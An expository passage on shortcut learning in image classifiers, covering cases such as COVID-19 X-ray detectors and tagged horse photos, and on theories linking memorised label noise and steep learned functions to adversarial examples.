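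In the scanner example, some diseased scans come from hospital B, so the mark and the disease don't always occur together. Many early COVID-19 detectors had no such cases to learn from, because their developers had taken all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took positives from a repository of 408 images collected from scientific publications and websites, and negatives from the NIH's 112,120 X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

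DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler models did no better in the new hospitals. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so the loss didn't come from infected patients whose lungs looked normal. Networks trained on the Spanish data, where both classes came from one region, also did badly on outside images. But even in the Spanish data, the positives and negatives came from separate repositories that covered different periods.

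The researchers then took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped their left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies them by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and by the reported significance level only four raised the negative image's score more. The marker can therefore dominate the output, though two images are too few to establish how often it does.

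Janizek explains in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the usual methods for weakening a shortcut fail when the source predicts the disease perfectly. In that case, no training image shows the disease without the source's traces, so the data provide no basis for training a model to use one rather than the other. DeGrave thought hospitals were probably not using such detectors widely, partly because they normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

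Testing on data from other hospitals can also fail to reveal a shortcut if the cue is common to all of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals too, and that differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets. They conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. Chest drains pose a similar problem because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) notes that the drain therefore correlates with the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on drains could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not yet received a drain.

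Later researchers have looked for specific cues in the datasets themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative images, the shortcut is available to any network trained on them. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection helps, although a dataset that passes these tests can still contain shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for.

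### Source tags, padding and lenses

The tagged horses are also a real case. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises local image patterns and takes a weighted sum of the summaries. They were almost equally good at ranking horse pictures above the rest, with the neural network scoring 81.60 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45.

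The researchers then made a heat map for each image, showing which pixels contributed to the output. The neural network's maps highlighted horses and riders, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier changed its output to "horse". The neural network still recognised the horse without the tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had automatically collected the benchmark's photographs from Flickr, and neither organisers nor participants noticed the tags for many years.

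Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector method divides each image into areas and gives each area its own inputs, so a few weights can specialise in the corner with the tag. The neural network had already been trained on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs with several horse-like classes, and could reuse what it learned there.

But the network had its own shortcut. It required square inputs, so the researchers had padded the images by repeating their edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heat maps by eye, and found it only after a program had grouped similar maps. They had partly created the cue themselves, since the original photographs contained sky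 but no padding.

A lens can also leave a trace that a network can use, even when the network learns without human labels. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut pairs of patches from photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch had relative to the first. They hoped it would have to learn about objects, for instance that a cat's ears are above its eyes. To prevent easier solutions, such as continuing a line from one patch to the next, they left gaps between the patches and shifted each at random by up to 7 pixels.

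The network also solved the task another way, by using chromatic aberration. Lenses focus colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image is a little smaller than the red and blue parts. The resulting colour fringes depend on the distance and direction from the centre of the lens. A network can use these fringes to locate each patch in the picture, and so determine the patches' relative position without using any information about the objects in them.

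To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the best tenth of images, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the difference between green and the other two colours from every pixel, so that red, green and blue values of 100, 130 and 100, for example, became 110, 110 and 110. People could barely see the change, but it removed much of the network's advantage, raising the error on the best tenth to 0.321. This is a fairer comparison with 0.255 than 0.371 is, because the best tenth of any set of guesses will look better than average.

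### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Larger models and datasets have not removed these traces. Ramos and colleagues, who recovered the camera's manufacturer from heavily masked photographs, also used some networks trained to match images with captions to identify the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy. The traces also affected which images the networks placed close together. For one version of CLIP, a widely used caption-trained network, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), against 53% for a network trained on ImageNet labels. Ramos and colleagues found that such traces can help or harm object recognition, depending on whether they agree with the object labels. They suggest that caption-trained networks are more sensitive because they are trained without strong random alterations of the images.

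In pathology, images carry traces of the medical centre they came from, since laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten general-purpose networks for tissue images and found that the medical centre was easier to predict from their outputs than the type of cancer. Mistakes by cancer classifiers built on these networks could be traced to images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 such networks, in which those with more training data tended to be more robust. None was fully robust, and correcting both the stains and the networks' outputs did not eliminate the losses in performance between centres. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), even the networks that did well on average had some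 samples for which the centre or a similar factor outweighed the biology.

Showing that a trace caused a failure is harder. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, trained a classifier on breast scans from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador and got an AUC of 0.737. They then added abnormal scans from two outside datasets, one of digitised film and one from China. The AUC on the Newfoundland test scans fell to 0.644 or 0.640 with one outside dataset and to 0.620 with both. A second classifier could tell the three datasets apart almost perfectly, even though all the scans had been processed identically.

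The researchers infer that the first classifier had begun to detect the source of a scan instead of disease. But when they also added outside abnormal scans to the test set, the AUC was only about 0.65, and this low score counts against their inference. Each outside dataset has more than ten times as many abnormal cases as the Newfoundland one, so a classifier that relied on the source should have scored far higher, as the pneumonia network did on its pooled test. The outside cancers were also more obvious than those found in screening, which may have contributed to the lower AUC. A network's outputs can contain a trace of a scan's source that a classifier built on them barely uses.

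### Unlearnable examples

With hospital data, researchers have to guess which cues a network could have used. They can avoid the guesswork by adding the cue themselves. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) does this to protect personal photographs from unauthorised training. It adds a faint pattern to each image, chosen to make the loss as small as possible. The procedure resembles adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum:

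$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The paper calls the pattern "error-minimizing noise", but it is an artefact that someone added on purpose. It is tied to the label, so it isn't noise in the sense of random variation.

Suppose every horse picture in the training set has a pattern that a network can easily recognise. Once the network uses the pattern to predict "horse" with near certainty, the loss is close to zero, and training almost stops before the network has learned much about the animal's shape. The network then does badly on new photographs, which don't have the pattern.

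The method works with one pattern per class, which is a shared cue, but it also works with a different pattern for each image. These individual patterns look like isolated noise but follow a common rule, so a network doesn't have to memorise them case by case. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) explains that they are almost linearly separable by label, meaning that one weighted sum of a pattern's pixel values is nearly enough to tell the classes apart. Yu tested this by generating artificial patterns with no property in common except linear separability, and they worked as well as the optimised ones. For ImageNet, generating them took seconds instead of dozens of hours. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on the same finding and makes its patterns using only linear classifiers.

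These experiments show that networks can learn an imperceptible cue in preference to a visible object. They don't show how often this happens with natural data, because the researchers designed the patterns to be easier to learn than the object, and a scanner's traces may be harder to learn.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training largely defeats the protection. The added patterns lower the ordinary loss, but an attacker allowed to change the image by a similar amount can still raise it. Because the attacker can cancel the patterns at every training step, they are of little use to the network, which then has to learn from the object. The paper counters this by choosing patterns that keep the loss low even after such an attack.

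### Adding or removing the cue at test time

Pasting a tag onto a picture of a car and making an adversarial example both change a model's output without changing the object in the picture, but they differ in how the change is found. An attacker typically uses a gradient. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not need one, because the tag was already in the training data and the model had learned to associate it with horses. The same tag can be pasted onto other pictures, and erasing it from pictures in which the model relied on it has the opposite effect.

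The changes also differ in size, and how much depends on the norm. Take a grey image of 200 by 200 pixels with values from 0 to 1. A tag that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each has a maximum norm of 0.5 and a Euclidean norm of √400 × 0.5 = 10. A faint perturbation that changes all 40,000 pixels by 0.02 has a maximum norm of 0.02 and a Euclidean norm of √40,000 × 0.02 = 4. The tag is 25 times as large in the maximum norm and 2.5 times as large in the Euclidean norm. If adversarial error is measured under a size limit that allows the faint perturbation but not the tag, a classifier can have low adversarial error and still mistake a tagged car for a horse.

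When a learned artefact is faint, changing it can produce an adversarial example. For instance, if a network has learned one faint pattern from its training pictures of horses and another from those of donkeys, replacing the first pattern with the second in a horse picture can change the network's answer to "donkey" while the picture looks the same to a person.

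## The view that memorised wrong labels cause adversarial errors

A network that has memorised a horse photograph mislabelled "donkey" gives the wrong answer on that image. An attacker could therefore cause an error by changing a correctly classified horse photograph into the mislabelled one. With a small training set, this would usually take a large and obvious change. But a larger training set contains more mislabelled horses, so the distance from any given horse photograph to the nearest of them shrinks. Once that distance is within the perturbation budget, the photograph counts towards adversarial error, however accurate the network is on ordinary photographs.

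### Wrong answers close to every input

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) turned this argument into a theorem in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* They compare a trained classifier with the best rule, the one with the lowest achievable test error, and count a training label as wrong if it differs from that rule's answer. They assume that the inputs fill a bounded region and that every input has some chance of getting a wrong label. The classifier must interpolate. It must also be consistent, meaning that the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the best rule shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Belkin and colleagues construct classifiers that meet both conditions.

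For any distance ε, however small, the theorem states that with enough training data, and with probability as close to 1 as one likes, every point in the region lies within 2ε of a point that the classifier gets wrong.

The proof starts by covering the region with a finite number of balls of radius ε. Every training example that lands in a ball has some chance of a wrong label, so with enough examples each ball will almost certainly contain a mislabelled one. The classifier fits the training data exactly, so it is wrong at that example, and every other point in the ball is within 2ε of it.

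A one-dimensional example shows how wrong answers can be rare even when every input is close to one. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, 1% of the training labels are wrong, and the classifier is wrong on an interval of width 1/*n*² around each mislabelled number, where *n* is the number of training examples.

| Training examples | Mislabelled numbers | Average gap between them | Total length of the wrong intervals |
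|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

With a hundred times as much data, the nearest misclassified area is typically a hundred times closer, while a random test input is a hundred times less likely to fall in one. In his later review, Belkin compares these small areas around mislabelled examples to raisins in bread. As the dataset grows, they spread through the whole loaf but take up almost none of its volume.

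### Why random changes miss and directed search succeeds

Belkin and colleagues analyse one method that makes the difference between random and directed changes easy to calculate. It divides the input space into triangles with training examples at their corners. Inside a triangle, the output is a weighted average of the three corner labels, with more weight on nearer corners. Suppose "horse" is 0 and "donkey" is 1, and the classifier answers "donkey" when the output is above one half. If all three corners are horses but one is mislabelled as a donkey, the answer is wrong only in the part of the triangle next to the mislabelled corner. That part is a smaller copy of the triangle with sides half as long, so it takes up a quarter of the area.

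With *d* inputs instead of two, the triangle becomes a shape with *d* + 1 corners, and the wrong part takes up 1/2<sup>*d*</sup> of its volume. That is less than 0.1% for ten inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit it is about 10<sup>−236</sup>, too small for any realistic number of random attempts to find. But an attacker can reach the wrong part from any starting point inside the shape by moving halfway towards the mislabelled corner. The output rises steadily along the way, so the attacker can follow the gradient even while the answer is still "horse".

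Belkin and colleagues point out that neural networks show the same contrast between random noise and projected gradient descent. The theorem explains only part of this resemblance, because it guarantees that a wrong answer exists nearby but not that an attack will find it. A classifier could be wrong only at the mislabelled images, with a flat output all around them, and a gradient attack would then have no gradient to follow. To explain successful attacks, we must also assume that a network's scores change gradually around the images it has memorised.

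### How much data is enough

Belkin and colleagues' theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data, but the effect can also be estimated for a finite dataset. Suppose every input in a region is truly a horse, and the region is so small that any two inputs in it are within the perturbation budget of each other. If it contains 300 training points and 1% of labels are wrong, the probability that all 300 labels are right is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the probability that at least one is wrong is about 95%. An interpolating classifier has to reproduce that wrong label, and an attacker can reach it from any input in the region, including those near correctly labelled points.

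Sanyal and colleagues extend this reasoning to many regions at once. They assume that there is a finite set ζ of centres, with a ball of radius ρ around each, and that:

- the balls together contain at least a share *c*<sub>1</sub> of all inputs;
- each ball contains at least *c*<sub>2</sub>/|ζ| of the inputs, where |ζ| is the number of centres and *c*<sub>2</sub> is a positive number no larger than *c*<sub>1</sub>;
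- all inputs in the same ball have the same true label.

Someone then draws *m* training examples and flips each label independently with probability η. Let δ be the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. If

$$m\ \geq\ \frac{|\zeta|}{\eta\,c_2}\,\log\frac{|\zeta|}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *f* that fits all *m* examples has an adversarial error of at least *c*<sub>1</sub> at a budget of 2ρ.

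For instance, suppose ten equally likely balls contain all the data, so that *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are both 1. With 1% label noise and δ = 0.05, about 5,300 training examples, or some 530 per ball, are enough for the attacker to be able to cause an error on every input. Test error could still be zero if the classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled training points, because test inputs will almost never coincide with those points.

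The result doesn't depend on the kind of model or on how it was trained. This is a large part of the view's appeal, since adversarial examples occur in many architectures. But the result requires strong assumptions about the data. In *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) object that it isn't clear why real data, or even MNIST, should contain such balls, and they offer evidence against the assumption that each ball has a single true label.

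### A theorem without dense, single-class balls

Paleka and Sanyal drop both assumptions. Their theorem uses the following quantities:

- μ is the distribution of inputs, and *C* is any bounded, closed region of the input space, with μ(*C*) the share of inputs that fall in it.
- ρ is the perturbation budget, and *N* is the covering number of *C*, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it.
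- *m* is the number of training examples, η the probability that a label is flipped, and δ the accepted probability of failure.

If

$$m\ \geq\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *f* that interpolates the training set satisfies

$$R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(f;\mu)\ \geq\ \tfrac14\,\mu(C).$$

Suppose 100 balls cover the whole distribution, so that *N* = 100 and μ(*C*) = 1, and let η and δ both be 0.05. The required number of examples is (800/0.05) × log 4,000, or about 133,000. The attacker can then cause errors on at least a quarter of all inputs.

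The quarter comes from two factors of a half in the proof. With two classes, at least one makes up half or more of the inputs in *C*. The proof considers only that class, here called "horse". The expected number of training examples that are horses in *C* is therefore at least *m*μ(*C*)/2. With high probability, the actual number is at least half of that bound, *m*μ(*C*)/4, or about 33,000 in the example.

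Next, we cover the horses with *N* balls and discard every ball that contains less than 1/(2*N*) of the horses. Since there are only *N* balls, the discarded ones contain at most half of the horses, so the remaining balls cover at least half. We therefore don't need to assume that every ball is well filled. We don't need the other assumption either, because we ignore the donkeys, so a ball may contain both classes.

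Each horse in the training set has a probability of at least 1/(2*N*) of landing in a given remaining ball, and a probability η of being mislabelled. In the example, the probability of both is at least 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025. With 33,000 horses, the ball should contain about 8.3 mislabelled ones on average, and the probability that it contains none is about e<sup>−8.3</sup>, or 0.00025. There are at most 100 balls, so the probability that any of them contains no mislabelled horse is at most about 2.5%, half of the accepted failure probability. The other half covers the chance that the training set contains too few horses.

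So every remaining ball very probably contains a mislabelled horse. Each ball has radius ρ/2, so any other horse in it is within ρ of the mislabelled one, and the attacker can move it there. The vulnerable inputs make up at least half of the horses, which make up at least half of *C*.

When the earlier assumptions hold, the new theorem can require fewer examples, because the sample size depends on *c*<sub>1</sub> instead of the smaller *c*<sub>2</sub>. But its guarantee is only a quarter of *c*<sub>1</sub>, compared with the full *c*<sub>1</sub> in Sanyal and colleagues' result.

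One can also choose *C* to suit the data. If 20% of all inputs form a cluster that fits inside one ball, then *N* = 1 and μ(*C*) = 0.2. With the same η and δ, about 2,950 examples guarantee an adversarial error of at least 5%. Dense clusters therefore become vulnerable with far fewer examples than the rest of the distribution. For images, however, *N* can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic dataset sizes.

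Choosing which examples to mislabel cannot do much more harm than flipping labels at random. Paleka and Sanyal compare uniform label noise with a poisoner who can place the same expected number of wrong labels anywhere. Random flips cause at least half of the poisoner's adversarial error if they get twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by roughly a logarithmic factor. Each of the poisoner's labels exposes a ball of inputs around it. With enough training data, random flips put a wrong label somewhere in most of the well-filled balls, and the doubled budget lets an attacker reach that label from anywhere in the ball. The comparison applies to uniform noise, and human labelling errors at the same rate appear to do less harm.

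### Memorisation is the condition

In these theorems, wrong labels do harm only if the classifier fits them. Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which two classifiers learn from the same noisy data and only one memorises. In a simplified version, each input is a number close to a whole number, such as 2.9 or 4.1, and its true label is "odd" or "even" according to the nearest whole number. Some of the training labels are flipped.

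A classifier that rounds its input to the nearest whole number has to give 2.9 and 3.1 the same label. It cannot fit the flipped labels, so it does best by following the majority label around each whole number. Given enough data, its test error is zero, and so is its adversarial error for any budget below 1/4. A classifier that can answer "odd" on any collection of intervals can follow the same majorities but give the flipped label to a tiny interval around each mislabelled number, which brings its training error to zero. Its test error can still be zero, but with enough data its adversarial error is at least 10%.

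Results on regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, also link fitting noise to adversarial error. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear models that fit noisy data exactly when the true function is itself robust. As the dataset grows, the ordinary error goes to zero while the adversarial error grows without limit. If the training values contain no noise, the exact fit stays robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) finds that no interpolating method, meaning one that fits the training data exactly, can reach the best achievable robustness. It also reports a "curse of sample size", in which more training data makes interpolating models less robust. The raisin-bread picture suggests the same effect in classification, since added data brings the wrong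 answers closer together.

### Experiments with flipped labels

To test the view on neural networks, Sanyal and colleagues built a task called toy-MNIST. They made 4,000 training examples by repeatedly copying either a single picture of a 0 or a single picture of a 1 and adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to its pixels. They then flipped a share η of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They attacked the network using projected gradient descent in the maximum norm, with 400 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 64/255, about a quarter of the range from black to white.

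When σ² was small, all copies of the same digit looked nearly alike, and the network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones from the rest. Its training error stayed high, while its test and adversarial errors stayed low. With a larger σ², each copy had enough random detail of its own for the network to recognise individual copies and fit the wrong labels. The training error fell to zero, the test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and the adversarial error rose more. At σ² = 1, there was a range of η over which the test error stayed very close to zero while the adversarial error increased considerably.

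The runs with small σ² suggest that wrong labels are harmless to a network that cannot memorise them, as in the odd-and-even example. These runs are an imperfect control, because changing σ² also changes the images. Comparing different values of η at σ² = 1 is cleaner, since only the labels differ.

Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full MNIST dataset with a network of four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They assigned random labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images, trained for 60 passes through the data, and attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at several budgets. For the same attack, the adversarial error rose sharply as the share of random labels grew, while the test error rose much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal give a rough reading of the published curves for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with added label noise. An attacker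 needed a budget of about 0.004 to reach an adversarial error of 80% when the noise rate was 10%, but only about 0.001 when it was 70%.

### Where the adversarial examples lie

If memorised wrong labels cause the errors, adversarial examples should lie near mislabelled training images. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on the toy-MNIST network. They recorded the activations just before the last layer and projected them onto the two directions in which they varied most. Most of the adversarial examples clustered around the mislabelled training images that the view predicts. For instance, a 0 that the attack made the network classify as "1" typically lay close to training 0s labelled "1".

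One would expect this if the memorisation view were correct, but the distances here are between activations, while the theorems are about distances between images. A network tends to place inputs that get the same answer near each other in its last layers, whatever the reason for the answer. Some clustering would therefore appear even if the attack had produced its errors in another way.

At σ² = 1, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than the attack's budget in a large share of their pixels. So the attack could not have turned a test image into a mislabelled training image, which is how adversarial errors arise in the proofs. If memorisation caused the errors, the network must have given wrong answers well outside the immediate surroundings of the images it had memorised.

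Paleka and Sanyal suggest how this could happen. Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and a few points are mislabelled. One kind of classifier is wrong only at those points. With few wrong labels and a small budget ρ, its adversarial error is only proportional to ρ. Another kind can only be wrong in T-shaped areas. The stem of each T meets the line at a mislabelled point, and its wide bar runs just above the line, within the attacker's reach. Test inputs lie on the line and almost never hit a stem, so the test error hardly changes. But an attacker can push any input beneath a bar up into it, so a few mislabelled points can make a large share of the inputs vulnerable.

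Real images similarly occupy a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and training gives a network little information about the rest. If the network's inductive bias favours broad, smooth areas away from the data, one memorised label could affect many inputs that are not close to the example carrying that label. Paleka and Sanyal present the T shapes as an illustration, not a description of real networks. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer have a harmful bias of this kind. If so, far fewer examples would be needed than their general theorem requires.

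### Stopping before the network fits the noise

Networks usually fit common patterns before wrong labels, so a developer could try to prevent the memorisation by stopping training in between. By iteration 20, the toy-MNIST network had learned to separate the correctly labelled training images but had not fitted the mislabelled ones. By iteration 160, it had fitted those too, and Sanyal and colleagues found many more adversarial examples than at iteration 20. They propose that this explains why early stopping had worked as a defence in earlier research. The result is also consistent with their observation that adversarially trained networks leave many noisy labels unfitted. But 140 more iterations change more than a network's answers on mislabelled images. Attributing the difference to memorisation would also require comparing the same two points in training for a network trained on clean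 labels.

Sanyal and colleagues hold that label noise is only part of the cause of adversarial errors. If they are right, early stopping cannot be a complete remedy. Belkin calls adversarial examples unavoidable for interpolating classifiers when there is label noise, but also thinks it plausible that several mathematical effects combine to produce them.

It can also be hard to know when to stop training. Developers normally stop when the error on held-out data no longer falls, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that this signal can be missing. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and added 1,400 pictures of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. As smaller or shallower networks fitted the car labels, their error on new cats and dogs eventually rose. In larger and deeper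 networks, this error was lowest after the network had fitted every random label, and it hardly rose afterwards. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

These results concern test error, so they don't contradict the claim that stopping early lowers adversarial error. But a developer who watches only the test error of a large network may see no reason to stop before the network has memorised every wrong label. To choose a stopping point for robustness, the developer would have to attack the network during training and track its adversarial error.

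## The view that fitting noise makes the learned function too steep

The theorems about memorised wrong labels show that there is a wrong answer near every input, but not how fast a model's output changes on the way there. This is easier to study when the targets are numbers. Suppose a network has to estimate a horse's age from a photograph, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the recorded ages contain random errors. Two almost identical photographs can have very different targets. If the inputs are 0.1 apart and their targets are +1 and −1, any function that fits both must change by 2 over that distance, which is a slope of 20. If the true ages are equal, the noise alone causes this slope.

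### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function *f* is the greatest rate at which its output can change:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

A perturbation of length ρ changes the output by at most ρ × Lip(*f*). If the constant is 1, a perturbation of length 0.05 can change the estimated age by at most 0.05. If the constant is 20, the change may be as large as 1. A low constant therefore guarantees robustness, but a function with a high constant may still be robust at the test inputs, because its steep part may be far from all of them.

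Close neighbours with different noise are common only when inputs have few dimensions. If *n* inputs fill a bounded region of *d* dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, so the slope needed to fit their noise grows as *n*<sup>1/*d*</sup>. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, credits a lower bound of this form to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For 50,000 examples, *n*<sup>1/*d*</sup> is 50,000 in one dimension, about 224 in two, and 1.004 in 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Unless real images occupy a region of far fewer dimensions, networks trained on them must be steep for some other reason.

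### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) propose in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that the learned function is too steep because the model has too few parameters. In many dimensions, random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, so a gently sloping function can fit any targets between −1 and 1. It only needs a bump at each training input that is as high as the target and falls to zero before the next input. But storing the positions and heights of these bumps takes *n*(*d* + 1) numbers for *n* inputs with *d* values each, or about 154 million for 50,000 images with 3,072 values each.

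A model with only 10 million parameters has 200 per image. It could reduce each image to 200 dimensions and put the bumps in that smaller space. This shrinks the distances between images to about √(200/3,072), or 0.26, of their original size, so the bumps have to be about 3.9 times as steep. According to the law of robustness, no other way of using the parameters makes the function much less steep.

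The law has these assumptions:

- The model has *p* parameters of bounded size, and its output changes gradually as they change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a limited slope is close to its average on almost all inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant *L* and any *t* ≥ 0,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\geq t\,\big]\leq 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big),$$

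 where *c* is a constant that depends on the distribution. Suitably scaled Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The targets are noisy. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the target for a given input, and it is above zero.

Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every function in the model class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε satisfies

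$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For an exact fit to random targets of +1 and −1, both ε and σ are 1. With *n* = 50,000, *d* = 3,072 and *p* = 10 million, the square root is √15.36, or about 3.9. It falls to 1 when *p* equals *nd*, which is *d* times as many parameters as the classical rule of one per training example.

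### Why smooth functions cannot fit noise by luck

The first step of the proof is to work out how likely one fixed function is to fit random data. For example, if *d* = 3,072 and *c* = 1, the isoperimetry bound implies that a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 differs from its average by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in a million. But to fit targets chosen randomly from +1 and −1, the function has to differ from its average by at least 1 on every example with one of the two values, which is about half the training set.

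Ignoring constants in the exponent, a function with Lipschitz constant *L* does this on one example with probability about e<sup>−*d*/*L*²</sup>, and on all *n* examples with probability about e<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>. For a class of *N* such functions, the probability that at least one fits all the examples is at most *N*e<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>, which is negligible unless *L* is at least about √(*nd*/log *N*).

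A network has infinitely many possible parameter settings, but nearby settings give nearly the same function, so checking a grid of settings is enough. With 1,000 grid values for each parameter, *N* = 1,000<sup>*p*</sup> and log *N* is about 6.9*p*. This gives the law with a logarithmic factor, which lowers the 3.9 in the example to about 1.5.

Bubeck and Sellke show that even when the fit is not exact, a training error clearly below the noise level means the function's outputs must correlate with the noise in the targets. The noise is independent of everything the function could have learned about horses, so the same counting argument applies. The argument fails without noise, because if the true function is smooth and needs few parameters, a small model can represent it and fit any number of examples exactly. Bubeck and Sellke think a version of the law may hold for noiseless data, but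 proving it would require analysing which of the possible functions training produces.

The law also depends on its other assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate it. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, offers a proof that two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activation functions can't do this, again up to a logarithm. If the inputs don't satisfy isoperimetry, the general bound that Peter cites lacks the factor *d* and is only of order √(*n*/*p*), which is 0.07 in the example.

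### How much the bound explains

A Lipschitz constant of 3.9 is not very high. The law uses a scale on which a typical input has a length of about 1, so with this constant, changing the output from 1 to 0 takes a perturbation at least 0.26 long, about a quarter of the input's length. The proven bound is weaker still, because Peter's version of the theorem has an explicit factor of 1/512, which reduces 3.9 to less than 0.008. Any function that takes the values +1 and −1 at two typical inputs, which are about 1.4 apart, already has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4, so the proven bound gives no new information at this size. Peter did not try to find the best constant, and the true limit may be much higher.

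Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training experiments on MNIST, in a passage they call "highly speculative". Robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If MNIST has 15 to 150 effective dimensions, *nd* is 1 to 10 million, which is closer to these parameter counts than the number of training images is. But the effective dimension is a guess, and the experiments measured accuracy on test images with perturbations limited in the maximum norm, whereas the law concerns the fit to training data and slopes measured in the Euclidean norm.

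The law also doesn't show that the function is steep at typical inputs. According to Bubeck and Sellke, a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared slope, as long as it is steep in a few places. Adversarial error depends on the slope near ordinary test inputs, so a high Lipschitz constant alone doesn't establish that adversarial error is high.

### Large networks can still be steep

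With more than *nd* parameters, a smooth fit is possible, but training may still produce a steep one. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) compared two simplified kinds of network. They measured sensitivity at a fresh test input as the slope there multiplied by the input's length. This measure is closer to what an attacker can exploit than the Lipschitz constant is.

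In a random-features model, the first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the last layer. Bombari and colleagues prove that, for many common activation functions, the sensitivity of such a model grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many parameters it has. So 64 times as much data doubles this lower bound. The proof assumes that the inputs have many dimensions relative to the number of examples.

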